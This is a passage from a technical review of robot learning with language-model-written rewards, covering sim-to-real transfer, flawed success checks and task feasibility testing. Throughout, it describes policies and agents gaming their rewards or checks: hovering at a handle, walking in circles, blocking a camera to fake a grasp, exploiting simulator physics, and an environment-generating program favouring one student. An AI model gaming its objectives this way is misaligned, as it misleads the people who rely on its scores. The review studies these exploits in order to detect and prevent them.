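In the third task, the Go1 had to balance and walk on a yoga ball. No earlier reward or physical ranges existed for this task. The simulator treats the ball as rigid, so the prompt for GPT-4 included a warning that the real one is hollow and bouncy. In the lab, with a person holding a horizontal leash, the robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds. Outdoors, with limits on its speed, it kept going for more than four minutes on grass and pavement, even while people kicked the ball.

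The ball experiment shows that DrEureka can produce a working policy for a new task, even when the simulator models the ball inaccurately. There is no other method to compare it with, so the experiment doesn't show how much each part of DrEureka contributed. The policy also relied on a motor model trained on data from real robots.

### Sixteen policies and no way to choose

DrEureka produces 16 configurations but provides no way to tell which will work best on the robot. Each policy trains under different physical conditions, so a high score in simulation may only mean that its conditions were easy. Ma and colleagues tested all 16 policies on the real robot and reported the best.

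The 1.83 metres per second is therefore partly a result of selecting the best policy. Someone who deployed one of the policies without testing the others should expect a speed closer to 1.66. But in further tests, the best policy matched or beat the human design on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet. Selection mattered far more for the cube, which the best policy turned twice as far as the average policy did.

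Testing every candidate was acceptable because the robot was small and most of the policies were safe. It could be expensive or dangerous with a heavier robot, or with policies like the 15 that failed without the bounds.

*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) treats choosing a policy as a ranking problem and aims for an indicator, computed before deployment, that ranks policies by their real performance. *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) uses simulation only to make a shortlist, picks the best of these policies on the robot, and uses the recorded data to improve the next round. DrEureka could adopt the second method directly if it first ran all 16 policies under the same simulated conditions.

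Simulation can sometimes rank policies correctly. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), five controllers for a small robot arm ranked in the same order in simulation and in reality over 45 matched layouts, although all five scored higher in simulation. But policies trained with the same reward and different only in their ranges of physical variation may be much harder to tell apart. *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in simulation carries over to the robot.

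### Sending real results back to the model

DrEureka never corrects its ranges after a real trial. Several systems from 2026 do send real-world evidence back to a model, but they differ in what that evidence can reveal.

*DexSim2Real* (Zeng, 2026) uses a vision-language model to score how realistic simulated pictures look compared with real ones, and adjusts the simulator to raise the score. This may correct lighting or colour, but pictures show little about friction or an object's weight, which a robot has to learn through touch.

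*Closing the Dynamics Gap through Self-Directed Robotic Interaction* (Zhang, Achenbach and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to fit a simulation to a real pool table. The agent builds a simulated table, plays real shots, tracks the balls by camera and adjusts physical values such as friction until the simulated shots match the real ones. It then chooses new shots where its simulation predicts worst. After 30 shots, its error in predicting ball positions was 0.91 centimetres, 72% lower than the best baseline's.

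That test used a second simulator with hidden settings in place of a real table. The baselines also barely improved on an untuned model, with errors of 3.20 centimetres against 3.25. On a real table, small flaws in the balls and the surface were hard to model, and the agent needed human prompting to rethink its camera software.

The clearest real-robot evidence comes from Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *SimEX*. Their agent writes control code for a two-armed robot instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning. It first practises in simulation and then gets five real trials, about ten minutes of robot time per task. After each trial it does the following:

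1. It replays the same program in simulation and corrects the simulator until the replay shows the same relevant behaviour.
2. It proposes several explanations for what went wrong and writes a repair for each.
3. It tries the repairs in the corrected simulator and picks one for the next real trial.

The finished programs succeeded in 26 of 30 real attempts at stowing plates, folding a towel and scanning barcodes. A simulation-only baseline modelled on DrEureka succeeded in 2. This shows that real feedback helps with writing robot code, but it doesn't test DrEureka itself, because the baseline also wrote code and set no randomization ranges.

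Correcting the simulator seems to improve results beyond what the real trials achieve alone. On seven barcode tasks, with a second simulator in place of the robot, the full method succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 58% for a version that repaired its code directly after each trial. A person still had to reset the scene between real trials.

*PyRUA-Dex* (2026) combines this kind of correction with randomization. After each round on a two-armed robot, it uses the discrepancies to update the simulation's physical values or task rules, and it varies only what calibration leaves uncertain. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) similarly recommends calibrating the simulator for two-legged robots first, then basing the ranges on measurements. These ranges can be much narrower than ranges chosen without measurements.

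Trained policies can benefit from real feedback too. In *F4R* (2026), a vision-language model finds the earliest visible failure in a video of the robot. The system rebuilds that scene in simulation, trains the policy further there and returns it to the robot. A simulator can also be corrected without a language model. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) adjusts the simulator's parameters numerically until the simulated sensor readings resemble those from a real legged robot, then retrains the policy. Language models proposed for this job should be compared with such a method.

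*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) avoids the transfer problem by having coding agents improve policies directly on real robots. The agents reached 99% success on tasks such as inserting pins, with up to eight tries per attempt. This requires automatic resets and success checks, which people helped to build. Real trials were also much harder to learn from. All three agents learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

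Real feedback therefore does much to close DrEureka's first gap, because a system can now correct a wrong guess about friction or mass. It has done less to close the second. SimEX uses a corrected simulator to screen repairs, but the agent must still judge how much to trust each simulated result. Neither SimEX nor the pool-table experiment tests whether simulation could have picked the best of DrEureka's 16 policies.

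## How policies exploit machine-written rewards and success checks

In DrEureka's test of the safety instruction, the policy that fell over on the real robot scored higher on F. An automated search can select such a policy because the search contains two optimisers with different targets.

Training changes the policy to raise the reward R. If some behaviour earns a high R and a low F, such as holding the handle without pulling, the policy may well learn it. The reward search changes R to raise F. It drops any reward whose policy does badly on F, which removes many exploits of R without anyone having to look at them. But F is the search's only measure of the designer's intent. If an unwanted behaviour scores well on F, the search keeps the reward that produced it and prompts the language model for similar ones.

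More search therefore narrows the gap between R and F, but it can widen the gap between F and the intent. Suppose that each reward independently has a 1% chance of producing a policy that passes F in an unwanted way and outscores every policy that does the task properly. The chance of generating at least one such reward is 15% in a batch of 16, 55% in a full Eureka run of 80, and 98% across five runs. Whenever one appears, the search selects it. Ma and colleagues also score each final policy at ten checkpoints and keep the highest score, which selects by F once more.

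*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, draws a related distinction between using a score to rank existing attempts and using it to train a policy. Errors in the score tend to average out when it is only used for ranking. During training, a wrong score in one rare situation can be enough to spoil the policy, because training moves the policy towards that situation.

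### Hovering at the handle

Suppose a reward function gives 0.9 for each step the hand is near the handle, and 10 when the drawer opens, which also ends the attempt. An attempt lasts at most 500 steps, the hand gets near the handle on the first step, and there is no discounting.

A policy that hovers at the handle for all 500 steps earns 500 × 0.9 = 450. A policy that opens the drawer at step 100 earns 100 × 0.9 + 10 = 100. The bonus for opening would have to exceed 360 for opening at step 100 to earn more than hovering. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering still earns more, about 89 compared with 61.

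The best policy under this reward hovers for 499 steps and opens the drawer on the final step, earning 460 points in total. A fitness function that records only whether the drawer opened would give it the maximum score. A real policy that waits this long will sometimes fail to open the drawer in time, but it then loses only 10 of the 460 points, so training does little to correct it.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that exploited a reward written by a language model, though in a grid world and not on a robot. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The reward included 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles. It collected a high reward but reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts.

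### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng and colleagues published a way to give partial credit without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for each state that is higher closer to the goal. Each step from a state s to the next state s′ then adds the following to the task's own reward:

`γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)`

The policy gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it moves to one with a lower potential. Without discounting (γ = 1), the additions along a path of T steps are

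`[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)`

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. With discounting, the same cancellation leaves `γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)`. If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an attempt ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on where the robot starts, so it shifts the return of every policy by the same amount.

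In the drawer example, the potential could be 0.9 when the hand is near the handle and 0 otherwise. The robot starts away from the handle, gains 0.9 on arrival, gains nothing for staying, and loses 0.9 when the attempt ends:

| Behaviour | 0.9 for every step near the handle | Potential of 0.9 near the handle |
|---|---|---|
| Hover for 500 steps | 450 | 0 |
| Open the drawer at step 100 | 100 | 10 |
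| Open the drawer at step 500 | 460 | 10 |

Moving away from the handle and back also yields no net reward, so a policy would gain nothing by walking in circles. Although the shaping rewards sum to zero, they can still speed up learning, because PPO relies partly on a network's estimate of future reward, and early in training that estimate does not yet include the later loss of 0.9.

The guarantee covers only the choice of potential. If the task's own reward is wrong, for example because it accepts a drawer that was knocked open, shaping preserves that mistake. Shaping also doesn't correct errors in the simulated physics. The guarantee applies to the best possible policy, which training may never reach. Wu and colleagues tried potential-based shaping to smooth the switch from a warm-up reward to the task reward on the simulated drawer task, using the policy's earlier estimates of future reward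 as the potential. Final success averaged 0.036 over eight seeds, compared with 0.163 for an abrupt switch. They warn that such a potential is useful only if the earlier estimates were good.

Language models don't usually write rewards in this form unless asked. Wang and colleagues note that their generated rewards don't have this guarantee. A bonus that the policy can collect only once per milestone doesn't accumulate, but it can still change which route is best.

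### Flaws in the reward or the rules of an attempt

The program that chooses training environments can also exploit its own score. Dennis and colleagues, who introduced unsupervised environment design, tried it on a simulated robot whose joints this "teacher" program could disturb. The teacher scored higher the further one student's return exceeded the other's. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, reports that the teacher applied noticeably stronger forces to one student and made things easy for the other. The researchers found this when training failed, but they never fully worked out how the teacher could tell the students apart.

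Many locomotion tasks end an attempt when the robot's torso drops too low. In another account from the collection, Batra and colleagues removed this rule from a humanoid task in 2024. They were looking for a wide range of gaits, classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and had assumed that no gait could score zero for both feet. The humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The rule was there to save compute and make training more stable, but it had also helped define what counted as walking.

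### Success checks that pass the wrong behaviour

The simplest flaw in a success check is that it is already true at the start. This is easy to test for by running the check on the starting state, and again after the robot has stood still for a whole attempt.

Checks that a robot can satisfy by accident are harder to find. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited 142 tasks from three simulated benchmarks, whose checks people had mostly written by hand. They found 61 flaws in 49 of the tasks. Forty of the flaws let a robot pass without doing what the instruction required, and 21 failed a robot that had done it. The flaws had several causes:

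- **A condition is missing.** A robot told to shake a bottle passes once it has lifted the bottle 3 centimetres.
- **The check reads an indirect signal.** Many checks in the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark read the command sent to the gripper and not the position of its fingers. A computer mouse counted as placed on a stand while the gripper was still holding it 21 centimetres above.
- **The accepted region is too large.** A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as being inside it.
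- **The verdict comes too early.** A stack of three blocks passes while it is already toppling.
- **The check adds a requirement.** A stapler placed on a mat fails because it is turned by 5 degrees, although the instruction mentions no angle.

Published policies do run into these flaws. In a task to press a bell, the policy π0.5 got credit for stopping above the bell and never once touched it. Another policy, X-VLA, fell from 95% to 20% on this task under a corrected check, while a third kept all its successes. Song and colleagues scored the same recorded attempts with the original and the corrected checks. These are some of the results:

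| Policy | Benchmark | Original success | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | RoboTwin 2.0 | 93.1% | 90.0% |
| π0.5 | RoboTwin 2.0 | 46.2% | 42.3% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa365 | 38.2% | 34.8% |
| VPP | RoboDojo | 30.0% | 39.1% |

The policies ranked in the same order on all three benchmarks, and most scores changed by less than five points. But the experiment only evaluated finished policies and did not train any on the flawed checks. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with the bell check as its reward would probably always stop above the bell, since touching it earns no extra reward.

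Wan and colleagues write that researchers have so far demonstrated this kind of exploitation of a final-state check in language models but not in robot policies. The humanoid that threw the package in the GPT-5 re-run of Eureka comes close to a robot example, because the measure that counted the throw as a success was also used to select the reward.

### Flaws in the simulated physics

A policy can also meet the written goal by exploiting an error in the simulator. In a 2020 experiment retold by Dharna and colleagues, simulated agents played hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. An agent could apply a force to itself even when it was off the ground, so the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall. In an earlier version without walls around the space, the hiders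 had picked up a wall panel and run away behind it endlessly. The researchers fixed this by enclosing the space and penalising agents for leaving it.

Errors in recent robot work are less spectacular but matter more, because the policy has to work on hardware. Two papers addressed such errors without changing the reward. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which trains a robot hand to grasp, policies often exploit unrealistic friction in the simulator and then fail on the real hand. Its training skips the approach to the object, during which many of these exploits arise, so the hand learns only to coordinate its fingers and adjust their force. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025), a hand had to turn a simplified object on a joint, and the researchers made the object thicker so that the policy would not learn to push hard against it from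 below.

Physics errors can also make a policy look worse than it is. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) cites the documentation of PhysX, a widely used physics engine, which warns that bodies that overlap at the start get pushed apart at high speed. The paper's audit traced faulty contacts in RoboTwin to one constant in the engine. Song and colleagues report that success on tasks with containers rose after a repair.

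### Instructions that do not match the code

Sometimes the reward, the success check and the physics all work as written, but the code defines a different task from the one in the instruction. One RoboTwin instruction requires the robot to lift a roller with both grippers, but the check passes a robot that uses only one. A RoboDojo task rejects an upside-down figure 8, although it looks the same either way up. GenSim's stacked cylinders are an example of this mismatch in a generated task. A policy can train on such a task with no sign of trouble in the numbers, so people find the mismatch only when they compare the instruction with the code or a video.

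### Do policies game machine-written rewards more often?

No study seems to have directly compared how often policies exploit generated rewards and human-written ones. The main experiments that compare the two kinds of reward, from Eureka to R2E, report success but not exploitation. Wan and colleagues find that robotics researchers have hardly studied how far a policy can optimise against a learned scoring model before the score stops reflecting the task, and that there is no shared benchmark for this.

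The indirect evidence is mixed on whether machine-written rewards and checks are more flawed than human-written ones. About 10% of the Eureka-style rewards that Yang, Tong and colleagues examined gave a high reward to policies that failed, but nobody made the same count for human-written rewards on those tasks. In Booth and colleagues' grid world, more than half of the human participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in some layouts. Song and colleagues' audit found flaws in about a third of the tasks, and people had written most of the checks.

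Wang and colleagues come closest to comparing how exploitable human-written and generated rewards are. On their key-and-door task, policies trained with the human-written reward succeeded in nearly every attempt. Rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote in one pass averaged 58% success, and nearly all of the variation came from differences between those rewards. On a harder task with a corridor, the human-written reward did no better than the generated ones, at 29% against 31%. These success rates don't separate exploits from other failures, though, and some of the generated rewards failed because of a bug in which the model confused the numbers that stand for actions.

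Who wrote the reward may matter less than how the resulting policies are checked. A person who writes one reward usually watches the resulting robot, but a search that tries 400 rewards produces far more policies than anyone will watch, and it selects the best one using a measure that may be flawed.

### Watching the terms during training

In the hovering example, plotting each reward term separately would quickly show the problem, because the term for being near the handle would stay at its maximum while the term for opening stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues automated a simpler check that raises an alarm if the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. It caught the agent that walked in circles, but it also raised false alarms when a policy was making slow progress. In a small test with three seeds, success on the corridor task rose from 71% to 100% after they switched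 the alarm off.

They also varied what the language model received before revising a reward:

| Feedback to the model | Key and door | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results, a list of common faults, and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Results and the list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

The difference between the top two rows could be chance, so most of the benefit may come from telling the model which faults to avoid. In a later test, three language models had the same list of faults when they wrote the first draft, and revision then had no statistically reliable advantage over writing a single reward.

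Traces of this kind compare R with F, so they cannot reveal that F itself is wrong.

### A measure that the search never sees

To catch exploits of F, the designer needs a second measure that influences neither training nor selection. Wan and colleagues propose scoring an early and a late version of the policy with both the training check and a panel of checks not used in training. They then divide the improvement on the panel by the improvement on the training check. If success rises from 20% to 80% on the training check but only from 20% to 50% on the panel, the ratio is 0.5, and half of the apparent gain is doubtful.

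For the drawer, the hidden measures could include how far the cabinet moved, how hard the hand pulled on the handle, and whether the drawer was still open a second later. Once someone uses the results to choose among rewards or adds them to the model's prompt, these measures become part of the search, and the evaluation needs a new hidden measure.

Nobody has yet tested the proposed method on a robot policy trained against a learned scoring model. The evidence comes from language models, where independent judges did not confirm all the gains shown by a weak training score, and the discrepancy grew as training continued.

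### Watching the robot

People who watch videos of a robot can notice things that no reward term measures, as they did in Eureka's small study of written comments. But they can judge only what the camera shows. In a 2017 experiment, people compared video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

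Vision-language models can review attempts more cheaply, but they make many mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 of these models could tell which of 2,197 recorded attempts, drawn from 14 sources, had succeeded. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where it depended on whether parts were really in contact.

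When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer that the robot had succeeded, and longer reasoning did not correct this. False successes are worse than false failures when the goal is to catch exploits. Cropping the video to the relevant spot improved the best model by about two points, and stronger models than those tested may do better. But the models were judging ordinary attempts, and training a policy on a model's verdicts would push the policy towards whatever that model misjudges.

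When code can read the simulator's state, it can test contact directly. In *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that control robots, the success check for placing a mug requires that the mug is in the right position, that it is touching the table, and that the gripper has let go.

### Trying to break the success check

Song and colleagues found their 61 flaws with SimAudit, which uses a language model to attack a check before any policy does:

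1. The model describes what the instruction requires, using only the instruction, and then what the check accepts, using only the code.
2. From the differences, it proposes up to four situations in which the check might be wrong.
3. It writes a short program that creates each situation in the simulator, where possible with the robot's own movements, and runs the original check.
4. A separate vision-language model looks at pictures from several angles and judges whether the robot has done the task. It never sees the code.

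Most of the 568 proposals were wrong. Only 183 produced the verdict the model had predicted, and the reviewer rejected about two thirds of those. Removing duplicates left 61, and two human annotators confirmed every one. The annotators also looked at 50 of the rejected cases and found no real flaws. The method is therefore precise, but nobody knows how many flaws it missed.

This goes further than the usual test, which shows only that the check accepts one correct solution, performed by a scripted expert. Song and colleagues repaired the checks by replacing indirect signals with physical ones such as contact forces, making the conditions match the instruction, and requiring success to last one second. They then confirmed that the new checks still passed 1,233 expert attempts, and kept the 61 situations as tests for later versions.

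Repairing a success check makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026) handles this by saving each repair as a new version of the task and leaving earlier attempts and their success criteria unchanged.

### When a model judges its own task

A language model that wrote a task may repeat its own misreading when asked to confirm that the success check is right, as with AnyTask's marbles and skillet lid.

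A reviewer does not always catch a missing success check. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which generates industrial robot tasks, uses a simulated user to answer the model's questions and review its proposals. In one trial, the simulated user approved two proposals in a row even though each listed a required pickup condition as "unmeasured", so no check would have tested it.

SimAudit reduces this risk by keeping the instruction separate from the code and hiding the code from the reviewer. Both steps still rely on AI models, which could misunderstand an ambiguous instruction in the same way. A person can guard against this with little effort by reading the instruction and watching a few of the highest-scoring attempts from more than one angle.

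## Checking that a generated task can be done

A flawed success check lets a robot pass without doing the task. A generated task can also be impossible to pass, for example because the mug is taller than the drawer it should go into. Finding such tasks before training starts wastes less compute.

The best evidence that a task can be done is an execution witness, a recorded run of a robot completing the task. The run requires a solver, which can be a motion planner, a script, a trained policy, a coding agent or a person steering the robot. Solvers are slow, so it makes sense to run quicker checks first.

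### From cheap checks to costly ones

Suppose the instruction is "Put the mug in the drawer and close it." In order of cost, the checks are:

| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | No error stops the program | Whether the scene makes sense |
| The objects load without collision | The starting scene is physically sound | Whether the goal is possible |
| The goal is not already met | The robot has something to do | Whether it can do it |
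| The robot can reach and grasp the objects | Each grasp looks possible by itself | Whether the arm can get the mug into the drawer without hitting the cabinet |
| A solver completes the task | This robot can pass the success check from this starting state | Other starting states, and whether the check matches the instruction |
| The completed run matches the instruction | The robot did what the instruction asks, at least once | Whether the check would also pass wrong behaviour |

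The first four checks can expose a broken task, but only a completed run shows that the task is possible.

The third check needs care when a goal has several parts. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which generates tasks for software agents, tests the target conditions on the starting state and rewrites any that already hold. That rule would be too strict for the mug task, because the drawer may be shut at the start and the robot still has to open it and close it again. For robots, it is better to treat a condition that already holds as a warning.

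A goal can also be tested without a solver, as *RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026) does for tasks with blocks. It first maps which block should support which, and rejects loops such as A on B, B on C and C on A. It then places the blocks directly in their goal positions and runs the physics for 50 steps while the robot stays still. The success check must pass, and no block may drift more than a centimetre over another 50 steps. A similar test would probably catch the tall mug, because the physics engine would push it out of the closed drawer. The test shows that the goal is stable, but not that a robot can reach it.

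For reaching and grasping, *FATE* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model to check, before any run, whether the robot can reach the objects, whether the objects allow the required action, whether the scene is physically plausible, and whether the task suits the robot's body. Such checks can wrongly reject a task, for example when a pot is too wide for the gripper but has a handle that fits.

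The last check compares a completed run with the instruction. *SciHorizon-eLab* (2026), which turns laboratory protocols into robot tasks, accepts a task only if its run passes tests of both the simulator's state and the recorded images. Comparing the instruction with the code of the success check takes less computation because nothing has to be run. In *RoboLab* (2026), the language model o1 did this for 812 generated tasks and flagged about 1% as misaligned, but it had written those tasks itself.

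### One record for each task

*Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (November 2026) measures how many generated tasks pass such checks. Its system, AgenticTask, uses two GPT-6 Astra agents in the kitchen simulator RoboCasa. One agent creates variations of existing tasks, and the other controls the robot and tries to complete the variations.

AgenticTask keeps everything about a task in one record. For moving a cup to the sink, the record contains:

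- the template, which is picking up an object and placing it somewhere
- the bindings, which link "object" to one particular cup and "destination" to the inside of one particular sink
- the kitchen and the robot
- the starting state, with the cup on the counter
- the success check, which tests whether the cup is in the sink
- limits on how the robot may do the task
- the instruction

If the agent swaps in a different cup, the instruction, the starting state and the success check all change to refer to the new one. This should prevent the instruction from naming one object while the code tests another. The check can still be too lenient, for example by passing a cup balanced on the sink's edge.

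A separate specification lists what must stay fixed and what may vary. When a check fails, the agent can try another permitted cup or kitchen, but it may not loosen the goal or the robot's limits, for example by moving the destination from the sink to the counter. Each check returns pass, fail or unknown, and a task stays pending if a required check returns unknown.

*RoboPlayground* lets its repair agents relax geometric constraints or rewrite part of the success check, which could make a task easier, as some of the GRS repairs did.

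### How many tasks got through

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts to construct a task | 20,323 |
| Tasks saved | 16,450 (81% of attempts) |
| Passed the physical checks | 62% of attempts, or about 12,650 |
| Completed by the robot agent | About 38% of the tasks it ran |

A saved task has not necessarily passed the physical checks. If all the tasks that passed are among those saved, nearly a quarter of the 16,450 did not pass. Of the 3,873 unsaved attempts, 3,441 were due to failures in the processes that build the tasks and 339 were duplicates, so most were not the fault of the task design.

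If the tasks that the robot agent ran were typical of those that passed the physical checks, about 24 of every 100 attempts would end in a completed task (0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.24). The paper does not report how many tasks the agent ran or how the researchers chose them, so it does not establish that they were typical.

In a direct comparison, the system saved 97.2% of candidates when the agent used the error reports to repair them, only slightly more than the 96.5% it saved by trying again with a new configuration. Repair took slightly longer per saved task (23.3 seconds against 21.6) and more than twice as many model calls. In the main run, 1,630 of the saved tasks had gone through repair, but the comparison suggests that new attempts would have replaced most of them. The comparison counts only saved tasks, so it does not show whether repair produces more tasks that a robot can do.

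The researchers separately inspected 400 generated tasks and looked for a continuous run that completed each one:

| | Single-skill tasks | Multi-skill tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 151 | 249 |
| Execution witness found | 34 | 1 |
| Unresolved: trial execution | 68 | 78 |
| Unresolved: interpreting the goal or the actions | 26 | 127 |
| Unresolved: software interface or restoring the task | 20 | 43 |
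| Unresolved: evidence about the starting state | 3 | 0 |

Witnesses existed for 23% of the single-skill tasks and 0.4% of the multi-skill ones (1 of 249). The other tasks were not necessarily impossible. For about half of the unresolved multi-skill tasks, the main obstacle was that the tools did not properly support the task's requirements, goal logic or actions. The low multi-skill figure therefore reflects the tools more than the tasks, but almost none of these tasks had been shown to work.

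### Impossible task or weak solver?

A failed run can mean that the task is impossible or that the solver is not good enough. AgenticTask sorts its robot agent's failures by apparent cause. Of all the tasks the agent ran, 38% failed because of its own planning, grasping or recovery, 12% because of software problems, and 12% because of suspected flaws in the task. If these diagnoses are right, as many as 88% of the tasks may have been possible, but only the 38% that the agent completed are proven to be. AgenticTask cautions that such a diagnosis does not prove a task impossible.

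The system in Wei and colleagues' *FATE* changes the scene if a task fails the checks before the run, and adjusts the solver if the task fails during the run, for example by changing the weights in a reward. This works only when the early checks are reliable, because if they miss an impossible task, the system keeps adjusting a solver that cannot succeed.

They also define feasibility in terms of the solver:

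`feasibility = share of the solver's possible policies that complete the task reliably`

The share depends on where the solver's search is likely to begin, and a task counts as feasible if the share exceeds a small threshold. A task that can be done therefore counts as infeasible if the solver has almost no chance of finding a solution. This definition is reasonable for choosing the solver's training tasks, but using it to judge a task generator would count the solver's weaknesses against the generator.

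One failed attempt is weak evidence that a task can't be done. A solver that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. The chance that every attempt fails drops below 5% only at 29 attempts. More attempts help if the solver was unlucky, but not if it lacks a necessary skill.

In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, GPT-6 Astra attempted 391 simulated tasks. It succeeded 28% of the time with only the robot's sensors, 45% when it could also look up the exact state of every object, and 68% when it could also return to saved points in the simulation. Because the tasks were the same, many of the original failures came from the solver rather than the tasks.

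A run that starts from a saved point partway through a task is less direct evidence that the task can be done, because it does not show the whole task in one go. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent experiment freely while it writes a control program, but accepts only a fresh, continuous run as a demonstration. The agent can see whether its practice runs pass the success check but cannot read the check's code, and the final test uses starting states that the agent has not practised on.

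**Using different solvers.** Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWits*, tested several solvers on generated tasks for a two-armed robot. Three of the tasks show how much the verdict can depend on the solver:

| Task | π0, a trained policy | GPT-6 Astra | Planner with perfect movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 86% | 70% | 0% |
| Put a ball on a tower | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Get water into a mug without moving the pitcher | 0% | 10% | 0% |

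People had recorded successful demonstrations of all three tasks by remote control, so all three were possible. Yet the domino task would have looked impossible if only the planner had been tested, as would the tower task if only the two policies had been. The planner's 100% success rate does not show that a robot could carry out its plans, because the test assumed that every movement it chose would work.

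Checking whether a task can be done should involve different kinds of solvers. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five trained policies on eight tasks, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. The policies tended to fail in the same ways, perhaps because all five had trained on the same dataset. Adding a sixth policy of this type would therefore provide little evidence about whether a task is possible.

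**Using a planner with full information.** Guru and colleagues kept only scenes in which a planner with access to the simulator's state succeeded, so they knew that the scenes were solvable. All five policies scored zero at picking an object out of a closed container, although the planner had done it in every scene. Filtering with a planner removes impossible scenes, but it also removes possible ones that the planner cannot handle. *The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion* (2026) describes planning results as conservative because another planner might succeed where the first one failed. Its method can also test the same task with a different robot, which helps to identify tasks that are impossible only for a particular arm.

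To check that *RoboWits* tasks could be done, three people attempted a sample of 60 by remote control, with two minutes per trial. They solved every task, taking 1.5 to 2.5 trials on average, depending on the type of task. The language model's proposed solution was feasible for only 55 of the 60, so a checker that tried only that solution could have rejected five tasks that can be done. Because the sample was only 60 tasks, a few percent of the full set could still be impossible.

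People also fail at many tasks, especially when objects move. In *RoboDyna* (2026), twelve participants controlling the robot remotely succeeded in 50.2% of attempts, compared with 14% for the best policy. On tasks that required predicting where an object would go, the participants succeeded 27% of the time when using the robot's arms and 67% when they could act on the scene directly. Many of their failures therefore came from the slow controls. Succeeding without the arms shows that a person understood the task, but the robot may still be too slow to do it.

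### When the simulator is at fault, or no solver is good enough

Sometimes the fault lies in the simulator rather than in the task or the solver. A robot cannot fold a towel if the simulated cloth does not bend properly. Zhang and colleagues test the simulator before their agent writes a control program. They run short trials of the necessary skills on several versions of the simulator, with different settings for materials, contact or motors. Of the versions that pass every trial, they use the one with the fewest changes. So far, they have written such trials only for cloth.

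Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, deliberately generate tasks that current models cannot do, so they cannot check a task by requiring a completed run. Instead, they require a demonstration of each separate interaction and allow artificial forces to help. For writing on a whiteboard, it is enough to show that the hand can hold the marker, the cap comes off, the tip leaves marks and the eraser removes them.

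Frontier models completed none of the benchmark's test tasks. The assisted demonstrations make it more likely that the tasks are difficult rather than impossible, but the robot may still be unable to combine the separate steps, and the artificial forces may have supplied strength or precision that it lacks. If a person completed even a few of these tasks by operating the robot remotely, that would be stronger evidence that the robot can do them.

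Tasks with no known solution are worth keeping, labelled separately from tasks shown to be impossible, because a better solver may complete them later. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that the coding agent ASPIRE succeeded at a nut-assembly task 9% of the time at first, and 100% of the time with the newer model Claude Opus 5.5.

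## Measuring the realism, diversity and novelty of generated tasks

The number of tasks is a poor measure of a task generator, because a robot may be able to do every task in a set and still learn little from it. For example, ten objects and ten containers make a hundred tasks of the form "put the X in the Y", but the arm may move in nearly the same way in all of them.

*BBSEA* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lists the 30 tasks that GPT-4 proposed for its robot, and several are nearly the same. The list includes both "move the red block closer to the drawer" and "push the red block towards the drawer". Three others amount to lining up a red block with a stick.

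Unlike GenSim and RoboGen, BBSEA starts from a scene that already exists. Software lists the objects on a table with their positions, states and spatial relations. GPT-4 uses this list to propose tasks and breaks each one into steps chosen from seven ready-made actions, such as picking, pushing and pressing. After each attempt, GPT-4 compares the object lists from before and after it to judge whether the robot succeeded. The successful attempts become training data for a policy. In a manual check of 3,697 attempts that GPT-4 had passed, 603 (16%) were failures, including 169 of 200 attempts to push a green block to the left.

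### How different are two tasks?

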